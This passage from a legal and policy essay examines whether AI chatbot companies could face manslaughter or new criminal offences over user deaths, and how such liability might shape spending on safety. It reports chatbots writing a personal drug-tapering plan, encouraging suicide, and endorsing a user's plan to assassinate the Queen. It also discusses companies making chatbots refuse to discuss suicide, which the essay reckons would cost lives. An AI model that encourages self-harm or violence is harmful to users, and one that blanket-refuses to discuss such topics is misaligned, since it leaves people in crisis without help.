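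The alleged chain of causation is short: ChatGPT wrote a plan, she followed it, the drug almost disappeared from her blood, and she died in a way that uncontrolled seizures make much more likely. Prosecutors would need the log to establish whether she had already decided to stop the drug before she asked. They have a second argument for causation, based on her appointment two weeks before her death. If she had told the doctor about the plan or agreed to the blood test, the doctor could have intervened.

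The medical link is hard to prove. If stopping the drug made Wan ten times as likely to die in that period, there would be a 90% chance that stopping it killed her, which was not enough in *Broughton*, the music festival case. A Swedish study of SUDEP published in 2020 found a 27-fold higher risk among people who had had a convulsive seizure in the previous year, which would imply a probability of about 96%. That figure would help prosecutors only if the drug had been preventing Wan's convulsions and they came back as she reduced it. If she was having them regularly on the full dose, her illness would be a strong rival explanation for her death.

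Her choice to stop is unlikely to break the chain of causation. She wanted to live, and ChatGPT allegedly reassured her about warning signs, so her decision was hardly informed. The company would have a stronger defence if it could show that her doctors had told her plainly that stopping might kill her.

OpenAI's usage policies have forbidden tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement since October 2025. That rule gives the company little protection if its own product wrote a personal dosing schedule three months later. In California, OpenAI would also rely on free speech, but the words were closer to a doctor's instructions to one patient than to a reference book.

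It is also unclear where an American trial could be held. Wan died in Washington State, and careless management in San Francisco may not be enough for a Californian court to try a killing in another state. Prosecutors in Seattle could consider second-degree manslaughter, which in Washington means causing a death by criminal negligence.

| Element | England | California | Evidence that could change the mark |
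|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Likely | Likely | Messages in which ChatGPT refused or deferred to her doctor |
| Gross breach or criminal negligence | Arguable | Arguable | Tests of medication advice, especially in Mandarin, and earlier complaints |
| Attribution | Arguable | Arguable | Records of the decision to restore GPT-4o |
| Factual causation | Arguable | Arguable | Her seizure history, pharmacy records, and messages from before 16 January |
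| Legal causation | Likely | Likely | Warnings from her doctors that she had understood |
| Overcoming the defences | Likely | Arguable | Every warning in the log, and how she responded |

### Comparing the two cases

Neither case is ready to charge. Even if every element is arguable, the case as a whole may be weak, because the prosecution must prove all of them. If a prosecutor had a 70% chance of proving each of four independent elements, the chance of proving all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. In practice the elements overlap, since one incriminating email can help prove both breach and attribution. The true figure would therefore be higher, but probably still below the 50% threshold that English prosecutors apply.

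Adam Raine's death has the fuller record of warning signs. He repeatedly told ChatGPT what he intended, and his family can point to rule changes with known dates and a contested launch. If internal documents support the family's account, prosecutors could give a vivid account of a badly run company. They would still have to persuade a jury that he would have lived if the company had acted properly, and California's separate offence of encouraging suicide may block their case.

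Bowen Wan's death has the simpler causal chain and a victim who wanted to live, but there is much less evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect it. It is probably the better prospect for a manslaughter charge if her medical history supports the prosecution and OpenAI's files contain a warning about medication advice. The investigation would also be easier to start, because a prosecutor can get her seizure records from her doctors in a few weeks. The alerts and test results in the Raine case are on OpenAI's servers, and the company's lawyers would contest every request for them.

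## Whether criminal exposure would change spending on safety

A company may spend money to avoid a prosecution even if the prosecution would probably fail. The standard theory of how punishment affects such decisions goes back to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. He said the idea came to him when he was late for a student's exam. He compared the price of a car park with the fine for parking illegally multiplied by the chance of getting a ticket, and parked illegally on the street.

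Economists have since added a great deal to the theory. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys work on topics including imprisonment, self-reporting and the effect of mistakes. But Becker's comparison is still central to the theory, and it is easy to apply to a chatbot company.

### When a safety measure pays for itself

If a company cared only about money, it would buy a safety measure to avoid criminal punishment when:

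cost of the measure < deaths avoided × chance of conviction per death × total loss on conviction

Suppose a company could hire people to review its most alarming conversations. They would cost £10 million a year and prevent two deaths a year. Suppose also that 1% of deaths lead to a conviction, and that a conviction means a £20 million fine, the top of the usual English range. The expected saving is:

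2 × 0.01 × £20 million = £0.4 million a year

The company would spend £10 million to save £0.4 million. The measure would break even only if the total loss from each conviction were £500 million (£10 million ÷ (2 × 0.01)).

The figure is so large because, under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the ideal fine equals the harm, scaled up for the chance of escaping punishment, plus the cost of imposing the fine. If only one death in 100 leads to a conviction, the fine has to be at least 100 times the harm. A loss of £500 million per conviction therefore amounts to valuing each death avoided at £5 million.

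That value is debatable. British transport officials use a little over £2 million when deciding whether a safer road junction is worth building, while their American counterparts use more than $13 million. The reviewers would be well worth their cost at the American figure. At the British figure, they would cost more than twice what they are worth, and a company that declined to hire them would not obviously have done anything wrong.

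The 1% is a guess, but deaths at work provide a rough check. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, counted 29 convictions under the Act between the first in 2011 and April 2021. About 145 people a year died at work in that decade, so there was roughly one conviction for every 50 deaths, or 2%. The average fine was just over £300,000, so the expected fine was about £6,000 per death. Most deaths at work do not involve a gross breach, so the risk was higher for employers that did commit one. But causation is much harder to prove after a suicide than after a trench collapse, so 1% looks like a high estimate of the chance of conviction.

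The simple sum leaves out that a safety measure can protect the company even when it fails to prevent a death, because a jury can convict only if the breach was gross. Suppose the company's poor monitoring contributes to 20 deaths a year and the reviewers prevent two of them. Because the company now looks responsible, the chance of conviction for each of the other 18 falls from 1% to 0.2%. Expected convictions drop from 0.2 a year to 0.036, which saves about £3.3 million in fines, compared with £0.4 million from preventing the two deaths alone. The reviewers would then pay for themselves if the loss per conviction were only about £61 million.

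Unfortunately, the incentive is to spend on whatever impresses a jury. An advisory council of eminent psychiatrists might impress one nearly as much as the reviewers would, at a fraction of the cost, without preventing any deaths.

Very large fines also have little effect on very small companies. A start-up with £5 million in the bank cannot lose more than £5 million, however large the fine. This matters because small companies run some of the riskiest companion apps.

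### What a fine leaves out

A conviction costs a company more than the fine, and the damage to its reputation is the hardest loss to estimate. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. A conviction that reduced the value of a company that size by a little over 0.1% would cause the £500 million loss in the example.

Share prices do not always react this way. In a 2005 study, Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found that American companies that had broken environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in penalties. Investors therefore expected hardly any extra loss of business. Customers may not much mind if a factory pollutes someone else's river, but they are likely to mind more if a product has harmed people like them, so a chatbot company would probably lose more business. However, a verdict would come years after the first news reports of the death, and much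 of the damage to the company's reputation would already have happened.

A convicted company could also lose government contracts. Under the Procurement Act 2023, British public bodies must normally exclude a supplier convicted of corporate manslaughter in the previous five years, unless they are satisfied the problem is unlikely to recur. For Microsoft or Google, which sell a lot to the public sector, losing those contracts could easily cost more than the fine.

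A criminal fine costs a company more than insured damages of the same size. Companies routinely insure against civil claims, and OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk in 2025. But English courts generally do not let anyone recover a criminal fine from an insurer, because this would defeat the purpose of the punishment.

Finally, individuals can go to prison. Kingsley Napley reports that after the two deaths at Greenfeeds, an animal feed producer, a senior manager received 13 years for gross negligence manslaughter, and her husband, a director, received 20 months. A company can pay its executives' legal bills and give them a bonus for launching early, but it can't protect them from a prison sentence. Prison may be the part of criminal law that rich executives fear most, but prosecutors would also find it the hardest part to use against an AI company, because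 so many people there share the responsibility.

### The case for relying on civil liability

Critics of corporate criminal liability argue that a government can get the same results from civil law at lower cost. Civil authorities can impose large penalties, bar a company from public contracts, order internal reforms and appoint a monitor, all without proof beyond reasonable doubt. Arlen's *Countering Capture* (2022) attributes this view to the American law professor Vikramaditya Khanna, among others. In a later article, Khanna suggested that anyone who thinks companies are not deterred enough should probably want less corporate criminal liability and more emphasis on civil liability and the liability of managers.

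PG&E agreed to pay $13.5 billion to the victims of several wildfires, including the Camp Fire, but its criminal fine for 84 deaths was about $3.5 million. A fine of that size is very unlikely to change the behaviour of a company that would ignore a compensation bill in the billions.

The argument is less convincing in England if civil liability means private claims. When a 16-year-old dies through someone's negligence, the parents can claim a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020, along with funeral expenses and usually little else. If the victim is an unmarried 23-year-old, the parents receive no bereavement award. Damages for the death of a young person with no dependants are therefore low in England, and many of the cases against chatbot companies involve young people.

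But Khanna and his allies are mainly thinking of penalties that the state imposes. The British regulator Ofcom can already fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. For a company with revenue of £10 billion, the maximum would be £1 billion, or 50 times the top of the usual range of fines for corporate manslaughter. If Parliament made sure the Act covered every chatbot, Ofcom could threaten AI companies with a far larger fine than a criminal court is likely to impose.

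Arlen responds that enforcers may not use the powers they have, because large companies can use campaign contributions and lobbying to persuade elected politicians to weaken enforcement. Civil agencies are more exposed to this pressure than federal prosecutors because the president and Congress influence who runs the agencies, and agency leaders control individual cases. Federal prosecutions are spread across 94 US Attorneys' offices, which rarely need Washington's approval to charge a company. Prosecutors can also push a civil agency to act by drawing attention to a scandal it would have preferred to ignore.

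Arlen wrote about federal enforcement, but a homicide case involving a chatbot would nearly always fall to the states. Her point about dispersed power seems to apply even more strongly to state prosecution. A company that has won over the White House and most of Congress still has to worry about a district attorney in Texas. Criminal law therefore has some value as a backstop, although a politically ambitious prosecutor can also bring a bad case.

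### How punishment can make companies less careful

A more troubling objection is that the threat of punishment might make chatbots more dangerous. Arlen described this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that looks harder for wrongdoing prevents some of it but also produces evidence against itself. If the evidence hurts the company more than the prevention helps it, the company is better off not looking.

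Criminal exposure could discourage spending on safety, as an invented example shows. A chatbot company that rarely examines its logs contributes to ten deaths a year. Prosecutors can prove a case in 1% of them, so the company can expect 0.1 convictions a year. A thorough programme of testing and log analysis would reduce the deaths to six, but it would also produce many memos about what had gone wrong, raising the chance of proving each case to 5%. The company could then expect 0.3 convictions a year, three times as many as before, even though four fewer people would die.

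Coffee (2022) describes a recent group of critics who think harsh penalties are counterproductive because they make it far more costly for a company to discover and report a crime. Hamdani and Klement make the related argument that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm can discourage its members from monitoring each other. They refer to the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after a criminal case.

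Chatbot companies have many ways to know less about the risks of their products. They could delete conversations sooner, or encrypt them so that no employee could read them. They could also stop running the long simulated conversations that reveal when safeguards fail. Privacy campaigners might welcome some of these changes.

Arlen's remedy is to make companies better off reporting their own failings than hiding them. American federal prosecutors can do this by offering a cooperative company an agreement that avoids conviction. English prosecutors cannot offer one in these cases, because English law allows deferred prosecution agreements only for economic crimes. A company that confessed to a gross breach would have to hope for a smaller fine.

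Companies also have less reason to avoid learning about risks if a jury can treat their ignorance as part of the breach. They have strong commercial reasons to study how people use their products, and a company that had analysed every conversation to predict cancellations would find it awkward to explain why it had never checked for signs that a user might die. Arlen herself is "strongly in favor" of keeping corporate criminal liability, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

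#### Refusing to talk

A company could also reduce its risk of prosecution by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, or by closing the accounts of people who mention it. In the earlier example, a chatbot saved 5,000 people a year and contributed to 3,000 suicides. If it refused to discuss suicide at all, the 3,000 deaths would be prevented, but the 5,000 people it would have saved would die. Total deaths would rise by 2,000 a year, while the company's exposure to a homicide charge would almost disappear.

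The law has no good way to correct this. A company is blamed for a death its chatbot contributed to, but gets no legal credit for a user who is still alive.

Doctors face a milder version of the same incentive, which leads some of them to order unnecessary tests. In a 1996 study of elderly Americans with serious heart disease, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that hospital spending on these patients was 5% to 9% lower in states that had restricted malpractice claims, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the care doctors provided under greater legal pressure apparently did very little good.

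A closer precedent is the 2018 American law that exposed websites to more criminal and civil liability for facilitating prostitution and sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, shut its American personals section within days of the Senate vote, although most of the section's users were looking for a date. Three years later, a government review found that federal prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once. So a company may respond strongly to a criminal law that prosecutors hardly ever use, but it may withdraw a service rather than make it safer.

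A chatbot company has less freedom to withdraw than Craigslist did. Craigslist's personals were free, whereas a general-purpose chatbot that refused to discuss sadness would annoy millions of paying customers. OpenAI's quick restoration of GPT-4o for users who missed it suggests that commercial pressure against withdrawing is strong. The danger of excessive caution is greatest for users who are expensive to help and bring in little money, as is probably true of many suicidal people.

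#### Reporting users to the police

If a company could be guilty of homicide for failing to report a dangerous user, it would be tempted to report anyone who sounded dangerous. A company with 800 million weekly users that reported one in 100,000 of them would send the police 8,000 reports a week.

Something like this has happened with images of child sexual abuse. American online companies must report the images they find and face fines for knowingly failing to do so. The national clearing house received more than 36 million reports in 2023, from companies and the public. Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that police struggled to work out which reports were urgent. Threats of violence would be harder to sort, because an illegal image is usually recognisable, while an angry message may mean nothing. A needless police visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

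The best reply to these fears is that manslaughter requires a gross breach. A company that reports credible threats, and keeps a sensible record of why it did not report the others, should be in little danger of conviction even if it makes a terrible mistake. But lawyers tend to think about the worst case, and if nobody knows what a jury would consider gross, a cautious lawyer will recommend leaving a wide margin of safety.

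### Evidence from other industries

Theory can't settle whether punishment does more good than harm. The broadest attempt to measure its effects is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It covers 265 studies of laws, penalties and regulation, many of which reported too little data to be combined with the others.

Punitive sanctions had no consistent deterrent effect on companies or individuals. Across ten results comparing companies at a single point in time, the average correlation between sanctions and better behaviour was 0.083, which could easily have been due to chance. In the two results that followed companies over time, it was slightly negative. Only studies of several measures used together showed a small but consistent benefit. The correlation for companies was 0.114, which, when squared, suggests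 that the combined measures accounted for only about 1% of the differences in their behaviour.

Simpson and colleagues called their findings inconclusive, and weaker studies tended to report stronger deterrence. Most of the evidence they reviewed also came from areas far removed from chatbots. Nearly half of the results concerned the environment, almost a third concerned financial offences, and 0.6% concerned consumer safety, apparently a single result out of about 160. The review also did not compare criminal punishment separately with civil penalties, so it can't settle the argument between Khanna and Arlen.

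A follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure with a significant deterrent effect on companies, but that effect was not consistent across types of study.

#### Inspections and penalties

Research on workplace safety is more encouraging, partly because injuries are easier to count than frauds. In California, safety inspectors chose some companies in high-injury industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more in the inspected companies (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign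 that the inspected companies lost sales or cut jobs.

The study was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had drawn the names and had to build their own comparison group. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

Later work generally supports the result. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, reviewed 37 recent publications from Europe and North America and pooled suitable results with older ones. Inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury, with a plausible range of 3% to 43%.

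A Canadian review, summarised in the Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015), found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to a citation or fine, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. The possibility of a future inspection was less effective. This weakens the case that a rarely used homicide offence would make AI companies careful, because such an offence deters almost entirely through the remote possibility of prosecution.

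The same review found moderate evidence that new safety laws had no effect on injuries, though smoking bans clearly reduced people's exposure to smoke. Emile Tompa, who led the review, suggested that new rules may work when they are clear and it is easy to see whether a workplace is complying. A rule that a chatbot must check users' ages is fairly similar to a smoking ban in both respects, but a duty not to manage a chatbot in a grossly negligent way is much vaguer, and compliance with it is much harder to check.

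#### Publicity

The most promising evidence for criminal law concerns public shaming. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about companies with serious safety violations. Its offices generally did so only for penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, according to the American Economic Association. Companies just above the cutoff were probably very similar to those just below it, except that their names appeared in the local paper.

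In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to measure how publicity affected other companies. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within about three miles. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. The effect shrank with distance but was still detectable at 31 miles. According to the Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

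A manslaughter charge would attract far more attention than an OSHA press release. AI companies also watch each other closely, so one prosecution might influence all of them, as a press release influenced neighbouring factories. But the comparison may not hold, for two reasons. First, Johnson found signs that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who were themselves at risk. A chatbot doesn't endanger the engineers who build it, though some might refuse to work for a company with a homicide conviction. Second, chatbot deaths are already front-page news, so a criminal charge would add to years of bad publicity, whereas OSHA's press releases told people something new.

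### The British and Australian offences

Kingsley Napley's lawyers believe the 2007 Act has had a "transformative effect" on how British businesses operate, but they give no figures. Deaths at work have fallen since Parliament passed it, from 247 in the year to March 2007 to an average of 145 a year in the decade to 2021, according to Roper.

It is very hard to know how much of this fall, if any, is due to the Act. Work had been getting safer for decades. Parliament also increased the penalties for ordinary safety offences in 2008, just as the financial crisis was reducing building work, which is unusually dangerous. Work has also become much safer in Germany, where companies cannot be convicted of manslaughter because the law does not recognise corporate crime and punishes companies only with administrative fines. Schubert and colleagues report that fatal work accidents there fell from 2,696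 in 1970 to 351 in 2023.

The Act may also be used too rarely to have much effect. The government predicted 10 to 13 additional prosecutions a year. Roper thinks this is an unfair standard, because it assumed 3% to 4% of work deaths would lead to a prosecution, and work deaths have since fallen. On that basis she would expect 40 to 60 cases in a decade, and she found 42. The pace has not increased. The campaign magazine Hazards obtained CPS figures showing 32 guilty and 11 not guilty verdicts between 2011 and 2024, or about three cases a year.

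Large companies have especially little reason to worry about being convicted. On Roper's figures, prosecutors won 28 of 36 cases against small and medium-sized organisations but only one of six against large ones. An NHS trust charged over the death of a patient after a caesarean spent nearly £500,000 on its defence, which a large AI company could easily afford, and the judge dismissed the case.

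The Australian record is similarly unclear. The Australian Capital Territory introduced the first offence of industrial manslaughter in 2004, and Queensland followed in 2017. Nationally, the rate of worker deaths fell from about 3 per 100,000 in 2007 to just over 1 in 2018, when only those two jurisdictions had the offence. Several more adopted it over the next four years, and the rate did not fall further. The national figures therefore show no clear effect from the laws, but this doesn't prove that they failed, because prosecutions take years and one bad accident can noticeably change the annual figures in a country with fewer than 200 such deaths a year.

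### What AI companies changed after suits and investigations

Chatbot companies have made several large changes since families began to sue them. The timing, shown in the table, suggests that outside pressure was important.

| Change | When | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI introduces a separate model for under-18s | December 2024 | Megan Garcia's suit in October, and a second suit from families in Texas |
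| OpenAI introduces parental controls | Announced and launched in September 2025 | The Raine suit a week before the announcement; a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing before the launch |
| Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s | Announced in October 2025, in effect in November | More suits, the same federal inquiry, a new Californian law and a Senate bill |
| OpenAI widens the circumstances in which it tells the police about a user | February 2026 | The Tumbler Ridge shooting, press reports about the attacker's account, and demands from Canadian ministers |

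OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off some features. If the system detects signs of acute distress, a small team reviews the case and may alert the parent. The teenager has to accept the link and can later break it, though the parent is then told. OpenAI announced these controls seven days after the Raines sued. It had presumably been working on some of them already, but the speed suggests they were feasible well before anyone sued.

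Character.AI gave up more, because teenagers were an important part of its audience and open-ended conversation was the main attraction. In its announcement, the company mentioned recent news reports and questions from regulators.

OpenAI's new rules on contacting the police are the clearest example of a company changing the exact practice that people blamed for a disaster. OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account under them. They are also the change most likely to produce the needless reports that critics fear. Outsiders can't weigh the useful reports against the needless ones unless OpenAI publishes how many reports it makes and how many turn out to be justified.

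Most of these measures protect children, although many of the people who died were adults. Parental controls would not have helped Zane Shamblin or Bowen Wan. Companies may have concentrated on teenagers because teenagers are more vulnerable, and perhaps also because a child's death damages a company more with juries, Senate committees and newspaper readers. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, that this had made it less enjoyable for many users, and that the company planned to relax the restrictions for adults.

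A prominent safety feature may not work, as the tests of ChatGPT for Teens showed. A company under pressure has a strong incentive to announce a feature quickly, but a much weaker one to check six months later that it still works. Regular inspections would help, but chatbot companies currently have no equivalent of an OSHA inspector who can turn up and test the product.

### Separating criminal pressure from the rest

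Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI began in April 2026, after all four changes in the table, so none of them can be a response to it. The closest thing to criminal pressure was the Senate bill, which would have made it a crime to offer chatbots that encourage minors to kill themselves. Its sponsors introduced it one day before Character.AI announced its ban, which is too little time to plan such a change, although the company may have known the bill was coming.

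So civil suits, reporters and regulators were enough to make companies act, without any serious prospect of a homicide charge. That supports Khanna's side of the argument. But the companies might have acted sooner, or done more for adults, if their executives had feared prison.

The effect of the Florida investigation on OpenAI's later decisions will be difficult to measure. OpenAI also has the most civil suits, the most users and probably the most press coverage, so there is no similar company to compare it with. A better test may come from Britain, where a company can be liable for crimes its senior managers have committed since the end of June 2026. If an AI company strengthened safeguards only for British users, and no new British regulation explained the difference, criminal liability would be a plausible reason. No company is known to have done so.

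Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important legal proceedings, including any they know a government authority is planning. PG&E disclosed the criminal investigation into the Camp Fire more than a year before it pleaded guilty. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta warn in general terms that AI could lead to legal liability or regulatory action, but no AI company is publicly known to have warned investors that it might face a homicide charge over its chatbot. The companies' lawyers may consider the general wording sufficient, or they may have made a calculation like the one for the £20 million fine and concluded that the risk is too small to mention.

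## Writing a new offence for AI companies

A legislator who applies the existing offences to Adam Raine's case may well conclude that the law has a gap. Manslaughter requires proof of causation, which may be impossible to obtain after a suicide, and complicity requires an intention that chatbot companies are unlikely to have. A new offence could remove either obstacle, but it could also be so broad that every company with enough users would commit it daily.

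### The proposals so far

James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is investigating OpenAI, announced the best-known American plan on 8 September 2026. He wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), his office released no full bill text and did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that legislators won't consider the plan before March 2027 unless there is a special session.

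The British proposal came closer to becoming law. In March 2026 the House of Lords added several chatbot offences to the Crime and Policing Bill at the request of Baroness Kidron, an independent peer. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) gives the text of one, which would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces tactics for real-world violence or that nobody had assessed for that risk. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes wider rules for users under 18, which covered content that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it.

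MPs rejected the offences in April (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them, but the offences do not seem to have survived. Clyde & Co describes a chatbot offence as part of the final Act, but according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), the final text brings chatbots under existing rules on illegal content. The new AI offences highlighted in Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* concern generators of intimate images and child abuse material.

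The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would punish a company that offers a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide. The maximum fine was $100,000 per offence, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size unless courts counted each user separately. A Tennessee bill originally went much further and would have made it a Class A felony, the same grade as second-degree murder, to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or to provide emotional support through open-ended conversations.

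### Which companies to cover

Uthmeier's plan would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the AI system, including one with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Practical control is a sensible test because it depends on what a company could have changed, regardless of how its contract describes its role. Distribution is a much weaker reason for blame, since an app store distributes thousands of chatbots that it cannot retrain.

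The legal test could also cover both the developer and the deployer when each is only partly at fault, which existing English law handles badly. A new offence could require the developer to give its test results to the deployer and punish the developer for hiding them.

If the new offence applies only to companies above a certain size, the threshold would make more sense if it were based on the number of users. Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, applies only to large organisations, which it defines by staff, turnover and assets. That definition could exclude a companion app with ten employees and a million users.

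### What to punish, and whether anyone must have died

Bereaved families would find an offence of causing a death the most satisfying option, but it would be the least useful to prosecutors because they would have to prove causation. Parliament could overcome *Kennedy*, the heroin case, by providing that a user's own decision to die does not break the chain of causation, but the jury would still have to be sure that the chatbot made a difference.

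Courts may also require proof of causation where legislators thought they had removed the need for it. Parliament made it an offence to cause a death by driving while uninsured, and did not mention bad driving. In *R v Hughes* (2013), an uninsured man was driving perfectly well when a driver affected by heroin veered into him and died. The Supreme Court held that Hughes was not guilty unless some fault in his driving had contributed to the death. If Parliament created an offence of causing a death by supplying an untested chatbot, judges might similarly require proof that the lack of testing contributed to the death.

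None of the current proposals requires a death. The case of Jaswant Singh Chail, which Krook discusses, shows why that could be attractive. In December 2021 Chail told his companion on the Replika app that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. "That's very wise," it replied. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went there. Nobody could be charged with homicide because nobody died, but the reply was as bad as it would have been if he had reached her.

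Uthmeier's plan requires a crime, so it would cover a chatbot that helped with the Florida State University shooting. Although Uthmeier has cited cases in which a chatbot encouraged a suicide, it is unclear whether the plan would cover them, because suicide is not a crime. For the plan to apply, Florida would have to treat the chatbot's encouragement as the crime of assisting a suicide. Another part of the plan concerns medical advice and might apply to a death like Bowen Wan's.

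Misleading a regulator is the easiest conduct to prove. Under the Online Safety Act, a company already commits an offence if it knowingly gives Ofcom false information in response to a formal demand. Suppose the invented company from earlier had answered such a demand with its executives' misleading summary of the safety report. Prosecutors would need little more than the summary, the report, and evidence that the sender had read the report.

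### What fault to require and what defence to allow

Lord Clement-Jones, who supported Kidron, called her proposals "strict offences", according to the Parallel Parliament record. On a literal reading, a company would be guilty if its chatbot produced the forbidden content, however hard it had tried to prevent this. Kidron cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help a user plan a shooting. On that evidence, most of the industry would have been guilty on the day the offence came into force. English judges usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind, so they might have read a fault requirement into the offence even though Parliament had left it out.

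Recklessness, the minimum mental state in the GUARD Act, is fairer but rewards companies that avoid finding out about dangers. Krook would deal with this by adapting systems intentionality, the Australian theory that a company's systems reveal its state of mind. A company with a poor safety culture and no proper process for testing its products would count as reckless.

A failure to test may show only that nobody thought of it, which is negligence. A drafter could get most of the benefit with a narrower rule. If a company released a model without running a required test, the court would treat it as knowing what the test would have revealed. Experts could establish this later by running the test on a saved copy of the model.

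Krook also proposes strict liability for developers, but only for "systemic risks", meaning harm to whole societies rather than to individual users, so a single suicide would not qualify.

Any offence without a demanding fault requirement needs a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions. The defence should also cover misuse. Krook would let a developer blame a user who bypassed its safeguards only if the method was sophisticated, which would exclude telling a chatbot that the question is for a novel.

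### Whom to punish

The Florida penalties include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activity in the state. Suspension would deter a company with billions of dollars more than the other penalties, but it would also cut off innocent customers, including people who find the chatbot helpful in a crisis.

Kidron's proposals included prison sentences of up to five years and personal liability for senior executives. Parliament has already accepted personal liability for narrower failings. The Crime and Policing Act can make individuals criminally liable when a platform fails to take down an intimate image within 48 hours. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says the Act also creates personal liability for senior managers of platforms that do not act on illegal content about knives. A manager can see exactly what those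 duties require. A duty to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide would be much harder to obey, because there is no single item to delete.

| Proposal | What it punishes | Fault required | Who faces punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida plan | Owning, controlling or distributing an AI that takes part in a crime | Not specified | Companies |
| Kidron's offences | Supplying a chatbot that produces forbidden content, or failing to assess or reduce the risk | None stated for producing the content | Companies and individuals, including senior executives |
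| GUARD Act | Offering a chatbot that encourages suicide | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Companies and individuals, by fine |
| Tennessee bill, original version | Training an AI to encourage suicide or provide emotional support | Knowledge | Anyone who does the training |

### Failure to prevent or breach of a safety rule

Section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010 lets a court convict a company without identifying a guilty director. If someone who performs services for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to show that better procedures would have stopped the bribe.

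The model does not fit chatbots well because section 7 depends on a crime that the company failed to prevent. A chatbot cannot commit a crime, and suicide is not one. The drafter would have to define what the company must prevent in some other way, perhaps as a reply that would break the Suicide Act if a person had written it intending to encourage or assist suicide.

If the offence required a death to which the chatbot's reply contributed, prosecutors would no longer have to prove, as *Broughton* requires, that proper care would have saved the user. They would still have to prove that the reply contributed to the death, and the company could still rely on *Kennedy* unless Parliament excluded it. If the offence required only the reply, prosecutors would not have to prove causation, and they could use the chat log to prove what the chatbot wrote.

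Liability would then depend almost entirely on the defence. A well-run building firm may go decades without anyone paying a bribe, but ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. If one reply in 10 million encouraged a user to die, OpenAI would need the defence 250 times a day.

The defence can also be hard for a small company to prove. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, although the firm had itself reported the bribery and argued that its modest controls were adequate for a business of its size. The company was dormant by then, so the judge could impose no useful penalty.

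The alternative is to make it a crime to break a specific safety rule. A regulator might require companies to test every new model in conversations of several hundred messages, or to have a person review repeated suicide alerts within a day. A death might prompt the investigation, but prosecutors would not have to prove that the company caused it. Causation would matter only at sentencing, where English judges treat a safety offence as more serious if it was a significant cause of actual harm. In America, a rule about testing would also raise fewer free speech problems than an offence defined by the chatbot's words.

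For chatbots, the safety-rule offence seems better than the failure-to-prevent offence. Experts still disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and it is fairer for a regulator to choose them in advance than for a jury to choose them after a death. The safety-rule offence also fits the evidence from workplaces, where inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries. But a company can obey every rule while its product does something terrible that the regulator had not anticipated, and a failure-to-prevent offence would cover that case.

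Someone also has to write the rules, and in Florida a bill to regulate companion chatbots died in committee in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1344*. A Florida House of Representatives bill would require companion chatbots to remind children every three hours to take a break. Compliance would be easy to check, but a company could comply fully without helping a suicidal teenager.

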